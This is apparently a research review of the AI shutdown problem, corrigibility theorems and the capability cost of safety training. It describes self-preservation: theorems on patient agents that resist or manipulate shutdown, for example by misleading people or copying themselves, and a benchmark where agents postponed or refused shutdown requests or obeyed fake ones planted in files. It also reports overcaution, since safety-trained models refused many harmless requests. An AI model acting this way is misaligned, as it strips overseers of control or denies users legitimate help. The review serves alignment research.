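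An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would escape this result. The second theorem shows why this neutrality is hard to maintain. It again assumes option set independence and transitivity, and adds completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Under these conditions, if the agent has no preference between two prospects, anything better than the first is also better than the second. With the payment of 10 in the table, for example, the agent would start preventing shutdown as soon as it found a way to earn 11 points by running. Developers could recalculate the payment each time, as utility indifference does, but Thornley notes that this violates option set independence.

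He illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one. An agent that cared less about the number of facts could be indifferent more often, but it would be worse at its job.

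The third theorem drops the assumption that an agent loses nothing by interfering with the button. Interfering leaves the agent less time for its goal, but Thornley shows that this loss cannot be relied on to deter a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for more later. The theorem assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. It also assumes that the agent considers two histories equally good if they have the same achievements at every step and the same shutdown time.

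Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes only modest patience. If people are going to shut it down after the first step, it can either find 50 facts before then or spend that step preventing the shutdown and find 101 facts at the second. It prefers the second plan, so it is willing to give up 50 facts to control the shutdown button.

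A more patient agent will give up more facts now to gain the 101 at the next step. If it values a fact at the next step 10% as much as a fact now, it will give up at most 10. At 50% it will give up at most 50, and at 90% at most 90. By the same logic, a patient agent that prefers to shut down will make sacrifices to bring about its shutdown.

The theorem gives the most an agent would sacrifice to control the shutdown button, but not how much it would have to sacrifice. If interfering always required more than the agent was willing to give up, the agent would leave the button alone. Developers could make this easier to achieve by training an impatient agent, but an agent that hardly cares about the next step is of little use. Thornley therefore sees a tradeoff between patience and shutdownability.

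Thornley also considers whether a useful agent could violate any of the conditions. An agent that didn't look ahead or prefer better chances would be incompetent, and he doubts that violating transitivity would help. Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button looks more promising. But punishing an agent for blocking access to the button may teach it only not to block access. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent meets an opportunity far greater than any in training. Nobody can yet inspect a trained model well enough to rule these possibilities out, so he concludes that such training is at most part of a solution.

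### Putting deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a related impossibility for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. It considers environments where the agent can switch itself off, after which it receives no reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step yields more than twice the normal maximum. In these environments, some catastrophes also produce a positive reward because the reward function fails to register the harm. No such reward function meets all five requirements, which Nayebi adapts from Soares and colleagues, in every such environment.

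If an agent's reward is at most 1 per ordinary step, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the agent can get a total of at most 10 by doing its job. If tampering raises the reward to 2.1 per step, the total is 18.9, even if the agent gets nothing for the step it spends tampering. Switching off gives a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to do it even during a catastrophe. Much of this conclusion is built into the assumptions, which give higher rewards for tampering and catastrophes than for shutdown.

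Nayebi's way out is to give the agent five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. The agent's score rises by the first weight if it waits and falls by the same amount if it acts alone, so the two choices differ by twice that weight. If the task can be worth anything between −10 and 10 points, the first weight must exceed 10 by enough to outweigh the other objectives as well. Nayebi proves that in a model with a single decision, the best strategy under such weights is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. A second theorem covers many decisions and objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly,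 and it sets an upper limit on the chance of a violation that depends on the size of the errors.

The weighted objectives still add up to one number. The agent avoids the impossibility because it earns a reward for deferring, but this reward also violates Thornley's condition that the agent be indifferent to attempted manipulation. His doubts about training therefore apply here too. Nayebi acknowledges that developers must still find training data that teach the five objectives accurately and carry over to new situations.

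The agent also cannot act without approval, so it waits for a person even when its own judgment is better. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good if people make bad decisions, and that an agent that resists control can do good.

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which human control does guarantee a benefit, or at least no expected loss. The agent must shut down whenever a person asks. It must also ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. People must be able to stop the agent at any time without harm, since it could otherwise make itself so indispensable that nobody would want to switch it off. Carey and Everitt note that this requires constant supervision, which may be impractical.

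### Uncertainty about what people want

Nayebi's model extends the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an agent tries to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide, and it gets no special reward for deferring.

Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without consulting the person is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 points on average if the person always decides correctly, because they stop the agent whenever the action would do harm. An agent whose goal is to help therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working. Carey and Everitt report that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this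 for people who give the best possible instructions.

But if the person decides wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth only 4 points, which is still better than acting alone. If the agent then becomes 90% sure that its action is good, acting alone is worth 8 points and waiting only 7, so the agent ignores the switch. With equal stakes like these, waiting beats acting only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent, so the agent has less reason to defer to people as it learns more about what they want.

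Milli and colleagues found in 2017 that obedience can conflict with achieving what people value. In the example, if the agent's 90% confidence is justified, always obeying would leave the person one point worse off on average. But if the true chance is 60%, an agent that acts alone gets 2 points instead of the 4 it could have had by waiting. Carey and Everitt consider mistaken beliefs like this a serious weakness of the approach, because an agent with a badly wrong idea of people's values may ignore the instructions that would correct it. Nayebi also cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that telling the person more can make an agent less willing to wait.

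*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) divides agents in the same way. An agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to weaken people's power to overrule it. This holds even if the goal is human welfare, because the agent can weaken that power without harming anyone. An agent that is uncertain of its goal prefers to keep that power in place, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and people are rational enough.

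### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley proposes agents that violate completeness. They have preferences only between trajectories, or possible histories, of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four in a short run, and likewise in a long run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. Having no preference is different from considering the options equal. Someone who thought two careers exactly equal would choose the one that then offered a slightly higher salary, but someone torn between them may remain torn. An agent with such gaps in its preferences can therefore prefer to do its work well and still be neutral about shutdown.

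The gap also blocks the third theorem. The agent has no preference between finding 50 facts before a shutdown and finding 101 after preventing it, so the theorem no longer implies that it would give something up to gain the extra time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines such gaps with uncertainty about what people want. Clark accepts that the argument of *The Veto Variable* does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

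*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an attempt by Thornley and several collaborators to train agents like this. The agents move around a small grid, collecting coins until time runs out, and can get extra time by stepping on a button. The researchers discount the agents' reward in a way that encourages them to choose at random between a short and a long run. They measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices across the possible lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

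These experiments show that, on simple grids, training can make a competent agent violate one of the theorems' conditions. An agent on a grid cannot deceive anyone or copy itself, so the results leave open whether the same neutrality would hold in a more capable system.

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long run and gets ten. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and gets 5.5 on average, but it scores 100% for usefulness because it always collects every coin it can in the time it has. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average about 500 fewer than an ordinary agent. With two possible lengths, it never loses more than half of what an ordinary agent gets, but with ten it could lose up to 90%. The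 researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Whether the loss matters depends on the job, since many tasks give an agent no legitimate way to extend its running time.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that dangerous agents would be hard to switch off. He considers a narrower problem than Thornley does, in which people ask an agent to stop because its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since in such a case people might welcome the agent shutting itself down.

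Thorstad challenges only one of the six conditions in the first theorem, indifference to attempted button manipulation. He notes that some decision theorists reject backward induction, transitivity or option set independence, but he doesn't rely on their arguments. A dog may want to eat something it has found and still drop it when its owner says so, because hearing the command changes its preference. Thornley's model contains no request to shut down. If it did, an agent that cared about people's wishes would not be indifferent between complying with the request and defying it, so the theorem would not apply.

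An agent could also comply without violating the condition, because a shutdown request gives it information. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 0, but an urgent request convinces the agent of a 2% chance that continuing will lead to a catastrophe worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth −10.2 on average, so the agent prefers to shut down. The first theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will help people switch it off.

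Both arguments assume that the agent cares about people's wishes or welfare, and the second also assumes that it believes the request. Thornley partly answers them in his paper, arguing that nobody knows how to verify that an aversion to manipulation is general and strong enough. Thorstad responds that agents would need special training only if they were otherwise inclined to ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, which he says is very different from failing to do everything people want. They therefore disagree about what training produces, which the theorems do not address. Thorstad gives reasons to expect many agents to violate the condition, whereas Thornley wants an assurance that a particular agent does.

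A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strange that function is in other situations. For a patient agent in an unfamiliar situation, each reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours staying on, made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is about one in ten.

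Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models learn general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one. Gunter and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this optimism by proving that if nearly optimal agents shut down soon in one environment, they will also do so in a sufficiently similar one. An important exception is what they call "playing dead", where an arbitrarily small change to the environment adds a state that looks almost like shutdown but from which the agent can return, and the agent may go there instead.

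### Shutdown requests in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2026 that some language models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated such resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how or why to shut down. He argues that only tasks where continuing does serious harm could provide evidence about catastrophes.

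In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each one off at a random point and inserted a request to stop. The request might announce an emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget, for example. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to verify who had sent it. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

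The 63,000 tests covered seven models and used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

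These figures bear only indirectly on Thornley's theorems, although he co-wrote the paper. They measure whether agents obey a request after it arrives, while the theorems concern attempts to influence whether it arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking. The agents' goals also came from their instructions, so the tests do not show how an agent would behave with a goal it acquired in training.

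The agents' explanations give some idea of why they carried on. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. Only the second reason resembles the preference in the theorems, and it appeared in about 0.8% of all responses there. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliance came from agents that continued after confirming that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 checked the signature and then postponed stopping because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

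An agent should obey genuine shutdown requests and ignore fake ones, but it faces another tradeoff between the two when it can't be sure who sent a request. Biyani and colleagues repeated the test without signatures, and separately hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored genuine requests, with signatures | Ignored genuine requests, without signatures | Obeyed fake requests, out of 32 |
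|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the three models that most often ignored genuine requests rarely or never obeyed fake ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of both. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to both obeying genuine requests and rejecting fake ones. The conflict resembles the one over public advice, because the agent cannot tell who is addressing it. Signatures identify the sender, and when they were available, every model except DeepSeek complied with genuine requests more often. Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the fake-request test with signatures, so it is unknown how much they help models reject fake requests.

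## Safety training and its cost in capability

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or to stop when told to, by training it further. This training can make the model worse at other work, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly before the training and 65% afterwards has a tax of five percentage points.

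The measured loss in capability from safety training depends on the tests used. A model may refuse a chemistry problem it can still solve because the question mentions a poison. A mathematics test would show no loss, even though the model has become less helpful. Safety also has to be measured, because a five-point loss in capability is a tradeoff only if the model became safer.

No theorem shows that a safe model must be less capable. Two theoretical results address narrower questions, one about a method called steering and one about how much reward a model can gain for a given change in its behaviour. The rest of the evidence comes from measured tradeoffs between safety and capability, which better methods can improve.

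### Steering a model towards safety

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers run the model on contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find the direction in which the representations differ. While the model is answering, they add that direction to its representations, multiplied by a number r that sets the strength of the steering.

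Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove one theorem about what steering gains and another about what it costs. They define alignment as the chance of an aligned answer minus the chance of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If it starts at B₀, then after steering it is at least

tanh(a·r + arctanh(B₀))

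where a measures how strongly the steering separates aligned answers from misaligned ones in the model's last layer. The theorem assumes that a straight boundary can separate them. In terms of odds, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2a). With a = 1, a model that gives aligned answers 25% of the time will do so at least 71% of the time at strength 1, and at least 98% at strength 2.5.

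The curve is nearly straight in the middle, where alignment grows in proportion to the strength, and flat near the ends. If the model starts with 0.5% aligned answers, a strength of 1 guarantees just 3.6%.

In the second theorem, helpfulness is the chance of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering towards safety randomly changes the scores of the possible answers. A model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to e raised to the answer's score. Take two wrong answers with equal scores, and let steering raise one by s and lower the other by s, while the right answer's score stays the same. The combined weight of the wrong answers goes from 2 to e^s + e^(−s), which is about 2 + s² for small s because the +s and −s terms cancel. Doubling the steering strength therefore roughly quadruples the loss of helpfulness.

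If x is the strength of steering, then in suitable units the gain in alignment is x and the loss of helpfulness is x²/2. The net benefit, x − x²/2, peaks at x = 1 and falls to zero at x = 2. Someone who cares twice as much about helpfulness would subtract x² instead, so the net benefit would peak at x = 0.5 and fall to zero at x = 1. In this simplified model, a little steering is always worthwhile, but too much does more harm than good.

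The theorem itself is weaker than the picture, because it gives only an upper limit on helpfulness. If p is the original chance of a correct answer, the limit is

p / (p + (1 − p)·k·(1 + c²r²/2))

where c measures the noise that steering adds and k, between 0 and 1, measures how tight the limit is. With p at 90% and both c and k at 0.5, which are plausible values given the paper's experiments, the limit is about 95% without steering and falls below 90% only when the strength passes 2.8. The theorem therefore doesn't prove any loss from weaker steering.

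The measurements followed the predicted curves. Wolf and colleagues steered the open 13-billion-parameter model Llama 2 towards harmless and non-racist answers, and steered its chat version the other way. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn alignment from negative to positive, with only a modest loss on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as international law and medical genetics. Steering the chat model towards racism also made it worse at such questions, so the loss in these experiments came from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction.

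Wolf and colleagues do not extend the theorems to ordinary training. They expect training to preserve helpfulness better, because it makes many small changes and need not add random noise to unrelated abilities.

### The most reward for a given change

When developers train a model from human feedback, they often limit how far it may move from its starting point, to try to preserve its existing abilities. They maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's distribution of answers differs from the original one. A smaller λ allows a bigger change.

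Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the exact gain in reward from doing this perfectly. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the original chance of answer y and r(y) its reward. The best possible model gives the answer with probability

π(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms, log(π/π₀) = r/λ − log Z. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the left side is KL(π‖π₀), the divergence of the new model from the old one. Averaged over the original model's answers, it is −KL(π₀‖π). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z and leaves

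gain in average reward = λ·[KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)]

For instance, suppose a model is equally likely to give a safe answer, with a reward of 1, or an unsafe one, with a reward of 0. With λ = 1, the best trained model gives the safe answer 73% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.23, and its divergence from the original is 0.11. With λ = 0.5, it gives the safe answer 88% of the time and the gain rises to 0.38, about two thirds more, but the divergence triples to 0.33.

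Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this frontier from the original model's answers alone, before any training. They tested three methods on safety and summarisation. Best-of-N came close to the frontier, but it has to generate N answers for each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms, fell well short, so developers who use them could in principle get more reward for the same divergence.

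This frontier is exact for reward and divergence, but these are only proxies for safety and capability. Suppose a model used to open its answers with "Hello" or "Hi" equally often and now always writes "Hi". The divergence is 0.69, twice as large as in the second case above, yet the model has lost no ability. The reward can also be inaccurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm from errors in a reward model can grow as λ shrinks, and that averaging several reward models reduces this harm.

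### Losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety training affects them. Its main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of the open model Qwen-32B-instruct that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal consist of a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long chains of thought.

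They measured reasoning by average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and safety by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

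Reasoning training had made the model far less safe, and each attempt to restore safety reduced its reasoning ability. One such attempt, DirectRefusal, left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Part of the drop in its average score comes from AIME 2024, a test that has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The model's correct answers on that test fell from 12 to 4. But its accuracy on a larger set of 500 mathematics problems also fell, from 91.6% to 48.8%.

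Two other reasoning models of the same size also lost accuracy on the science test. The accuracy of one, LIMO32B, fell from 49.5% to 41.4% after SafeChain training, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The measure of harmfulness is also broader than it sounds, as Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word.

Huang and colleagues say the tradeoff between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. Their experiments show a large tradeoff with two datasets and one training method, but they do not test whether better data could avoid it.

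### Agents that guess and agents that ask

An AI agent can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In one task from ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks with simulated tools, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. One agent guessed a new dose.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used these tasks to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows a model pairs of attempts at a task and teaches it to prefer the better one. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut trained the models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on the average of the two scores.

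Across all these versions, the models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave a result on the same line, with no clear improvement in both, even though the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful.

Safety was also much harder to undo than helpfulness. Models that Plaut trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, compared with models trained only for helpfulness. Models trained in the reverse order kept only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain.

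The scoring may explain some of this. Plaut wanted to measure helpfulness separately, so he removed every mention of safety from its scoring instructions. The table gives typical scores for four kinds of behaviour.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing details and offers the user clear options | 3 | 2 |
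| Looks up what it needs, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

The agent that guessed the dose scored 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the correct dose and scored 2. A doctor would surely find the question more helpful than the guess, so the lower score in this case comes from how helpfulness was defined.

But an agent that finds the missing information and then acts safely gets full marks on both, so the scoring does not force a tradeoff. Across the attempts in the training data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). The trained models still failed to find the strategies that do well on both. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a deeper conflict. Too little data is a plausible cause, because the combined goal had far fewer training pairs than either goal alone.

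### Keeping safety training away from other skills

If safety training damages other skills by changing parameters those skills depend on, developers could try to avoid those changes. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces errors on the safety examples. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues calculate which directions matter most for small sets of general examples and remove any movement along those directions from the safety step. For example, if a step would change one parameter by 3 and another by 4, and only the first affects general ability, their method changes only the second.

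To a first approximation, the step then has no effect on the general examples. The model may still lose some abilities, because the approximation gets worse with larger steps and the examples cannot represent every skill.

The researchers compared this orthogonal gradient projection with ordinary training on the same 10,000 safety examples. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B after two stages of safety training. Higher scores are better.

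| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

Projection recovered more than half of the lost ability to follow instructions, but the model scored worse on both of these safety tests than after ordinary training. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from trading safety for capability. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were better. When that model was trained with DPO alone, projection raised its StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6 and its WildChat score from 41.4 to 49.4, and hardly changed most general scores.

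The paper's headline figure for Llama is an average gain of 33.0% with projection, against 19.7% without it. This is an average of relative changes over ten tests, so the rise on SimpleQA from 1.9% to 3.3% counts as a gain of 73%, five times as much as the 14% fall in instruction following. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be higher for training without projection, at 31.4% against 28.6%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

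### Safety examples in the model's own words

Safety training may also reduce capability because of the style of its examples. Developers often take these from another model, so the training teaches an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model they were about to train rewrite the examples in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original example instead.

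The model, source data and training settings stayed the same. The model, s1.1-7B, is a smaller model related to the one Huang and colleagues tested. At the start, it averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning tests and responded safely to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
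|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, rewriting the examples doubled reasoning accuracy and left the average safety score unchanged, so most of the original loss in reasoning was unnecessary for that level of safety. With DirectRefusal, reasoning also improved, but the model became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. Its share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a test of this resistance, fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

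Safety training still lowered reasoning accuracy by at least nine points. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that safety training may mostly activate knowledge the model already has, which would help explain why it need not change the model much.

### Changing only a few words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of a small change further. It first steers a copy of the model so strongly that the copy refuses every request, including harmless ones. It then identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities the steering most consistently raises. Finally, it trains the original model on 100 harmful requests to imitate only the copy's probabilities for those 50 tokens.

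| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The capability scores, which average five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming, barely changed. But these models already gave harmful responses to at most about 5% of the test requests, compared with 60% for s1.1-32B. A method that makes an already safe model slightly safer can be expected to reduce its capability only slightly, so the results do not show that SafeSteer could make an unsafe reasoning model safe with so little loss of capability.

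Li and colleagues compared SafeSteer with other methods on the same models and tests, but SafeSteer used less than 1% as much training data. This makes its results on the two Qwen models, where it was the safest method, more impressive. On Llama 3 8B, another method reduced harmful responses to 2.5% with about the same capability.

### Rewards for safety and reasoning together

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models with separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. They call the rewards verifiable, but another language model assigns the safety scores using written guidelines.

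The training also includes mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. When a safety step would make reasoning worse, the method removes the part of the step that conflicts with reasoning. Unlike the projection in the Llama experiment, it leaves the step unchanged if safety and reasoning improve together.

On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The safety tests included jailbreaks and checks on the chain of thought, so they were more demanding than those for SafeSteer. The loss was larger in programming, where the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7. In a 14-billion-parameter version, both averages rose.

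The paper describes this as effectively eliminating the safety tax. The model kept most of its ability to reason, but it also refused more harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model's main safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests on three tests, compared with 5% before training. These tests use requests that look harmful, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced these refusals to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

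Most of the result comes from parts of the method other than the projection, including the mixture of safety and reasoning data. Without the projection, the model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on mathematics and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Rewording the training examples can double a model's reasoning accuracy at the same level of safety, so the large losses in the early studies are better explained by weaknesses in particular datasets and methods than by an unavoidable tradeoff. The smaller losses that remain are harder to interpret. They could disappear with further work, or they could reflect a real conflict over ambiguous requests, where refusing more harmful requests also means refusing some harmless ones.

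How researchers score helpfulness matters most in this second kind of case. If a test gives full marks for guessing a patient's dose, a model that learns to ask instead of guessing will appear to have lost capability. A mathematics test will miss the loss when a model learns to refuse harmless questions. Researchers who report a small loss of capability should therefore also report wrongful refusals, and those who report a large one should check whether a sensible user would have preferred the unsafe answer.

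Most of these experiments used open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The largest model was the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which Sun and colleagues trained in *SAVeR²*. After training, it reasoned safely on 73% of harmful requests, up from 38%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This drop is small, but one knowledge test is weak evidence of how the training affected programming or long tasks.

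Commercial models provide some indirect evidence. In Plaut's collection of attempts at the ToolEmu tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was much safer than its older GPT-4.1, scoring 2.51 against 1.77, and equally helpful, with both scoring 2.60. Some open models scored slightly higher for helpfulness, but none scored above 1.80 for safety. However, GPT-5.1 is also more capable than GPT-4.1, so it might have been even more helpful without its safety training.

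Measuring directly how much capability a model loses to safety training requires testing the same model before and after that training, and outsiders cannot test the earlier version of a closed model. However, Anthropic published steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and Wolf and colleagues report that alignment and helpfulness in those experiments followed trends similar to those in their own tests. Developers also protect their strongest models with separate filters, which block some legitimate requests because they cannot identify who is asking. Comparing a model before and after training would not account for these blocked requests.

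## Proposals to limit generality or autonomy in order to keep control

Some researchers doubt that safety training, which tries to make a model safer without taking away its abilities, can work for the most capable systems. They argue that people lose control of a system as it becomes more capable, so developers should limit traits such as the breadth of its abilities or its freedom to act alone. No theorem shows that control must fall as capability rises, and the proofs that supporters cite establish much less.

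### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control over a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
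- Aligned control: the car guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control over AI. Explicit control, where the system follows orders literally, is unsafe because people give ambiguous, mistaken and malicious orders. Under delegated control, the system decides what to do, so people are not in charge. He describes the other two, implicit and aligned control, as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

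His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" Whether a system obeys or disobeys this order, it has disobeyed. Brcic and Yampolskiy object that this reasoning would also apply to people, and say the status of the other three kinds of control needs more research.

The proof also does not depend on capability. A very simple program that accepted the order would face the same contradiction. Designers can avoid the contradiction by limiting the orders a system accepts. Yampolskiy himself calls a fixed tic-tac-toe program fully controllable.

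He makes a separate argument against delegated control. He says a superintelligent adviser would be of little use if it shared our values, so it would have to impose its own values on people or replace them with others who held those values. But an adviser with the same values can still be useful because it knows more, as a doctor does when both doctor and patient want the patient to recover.

A chart in his paper illustrates his claim that control falls and autonomy rises as capability grows, but it does not plot measured data. He accepts that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He rejects partial safety only where humanity's survival is at stake.

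### The law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also relies on control theory, including the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the variety of disturbances it faces.

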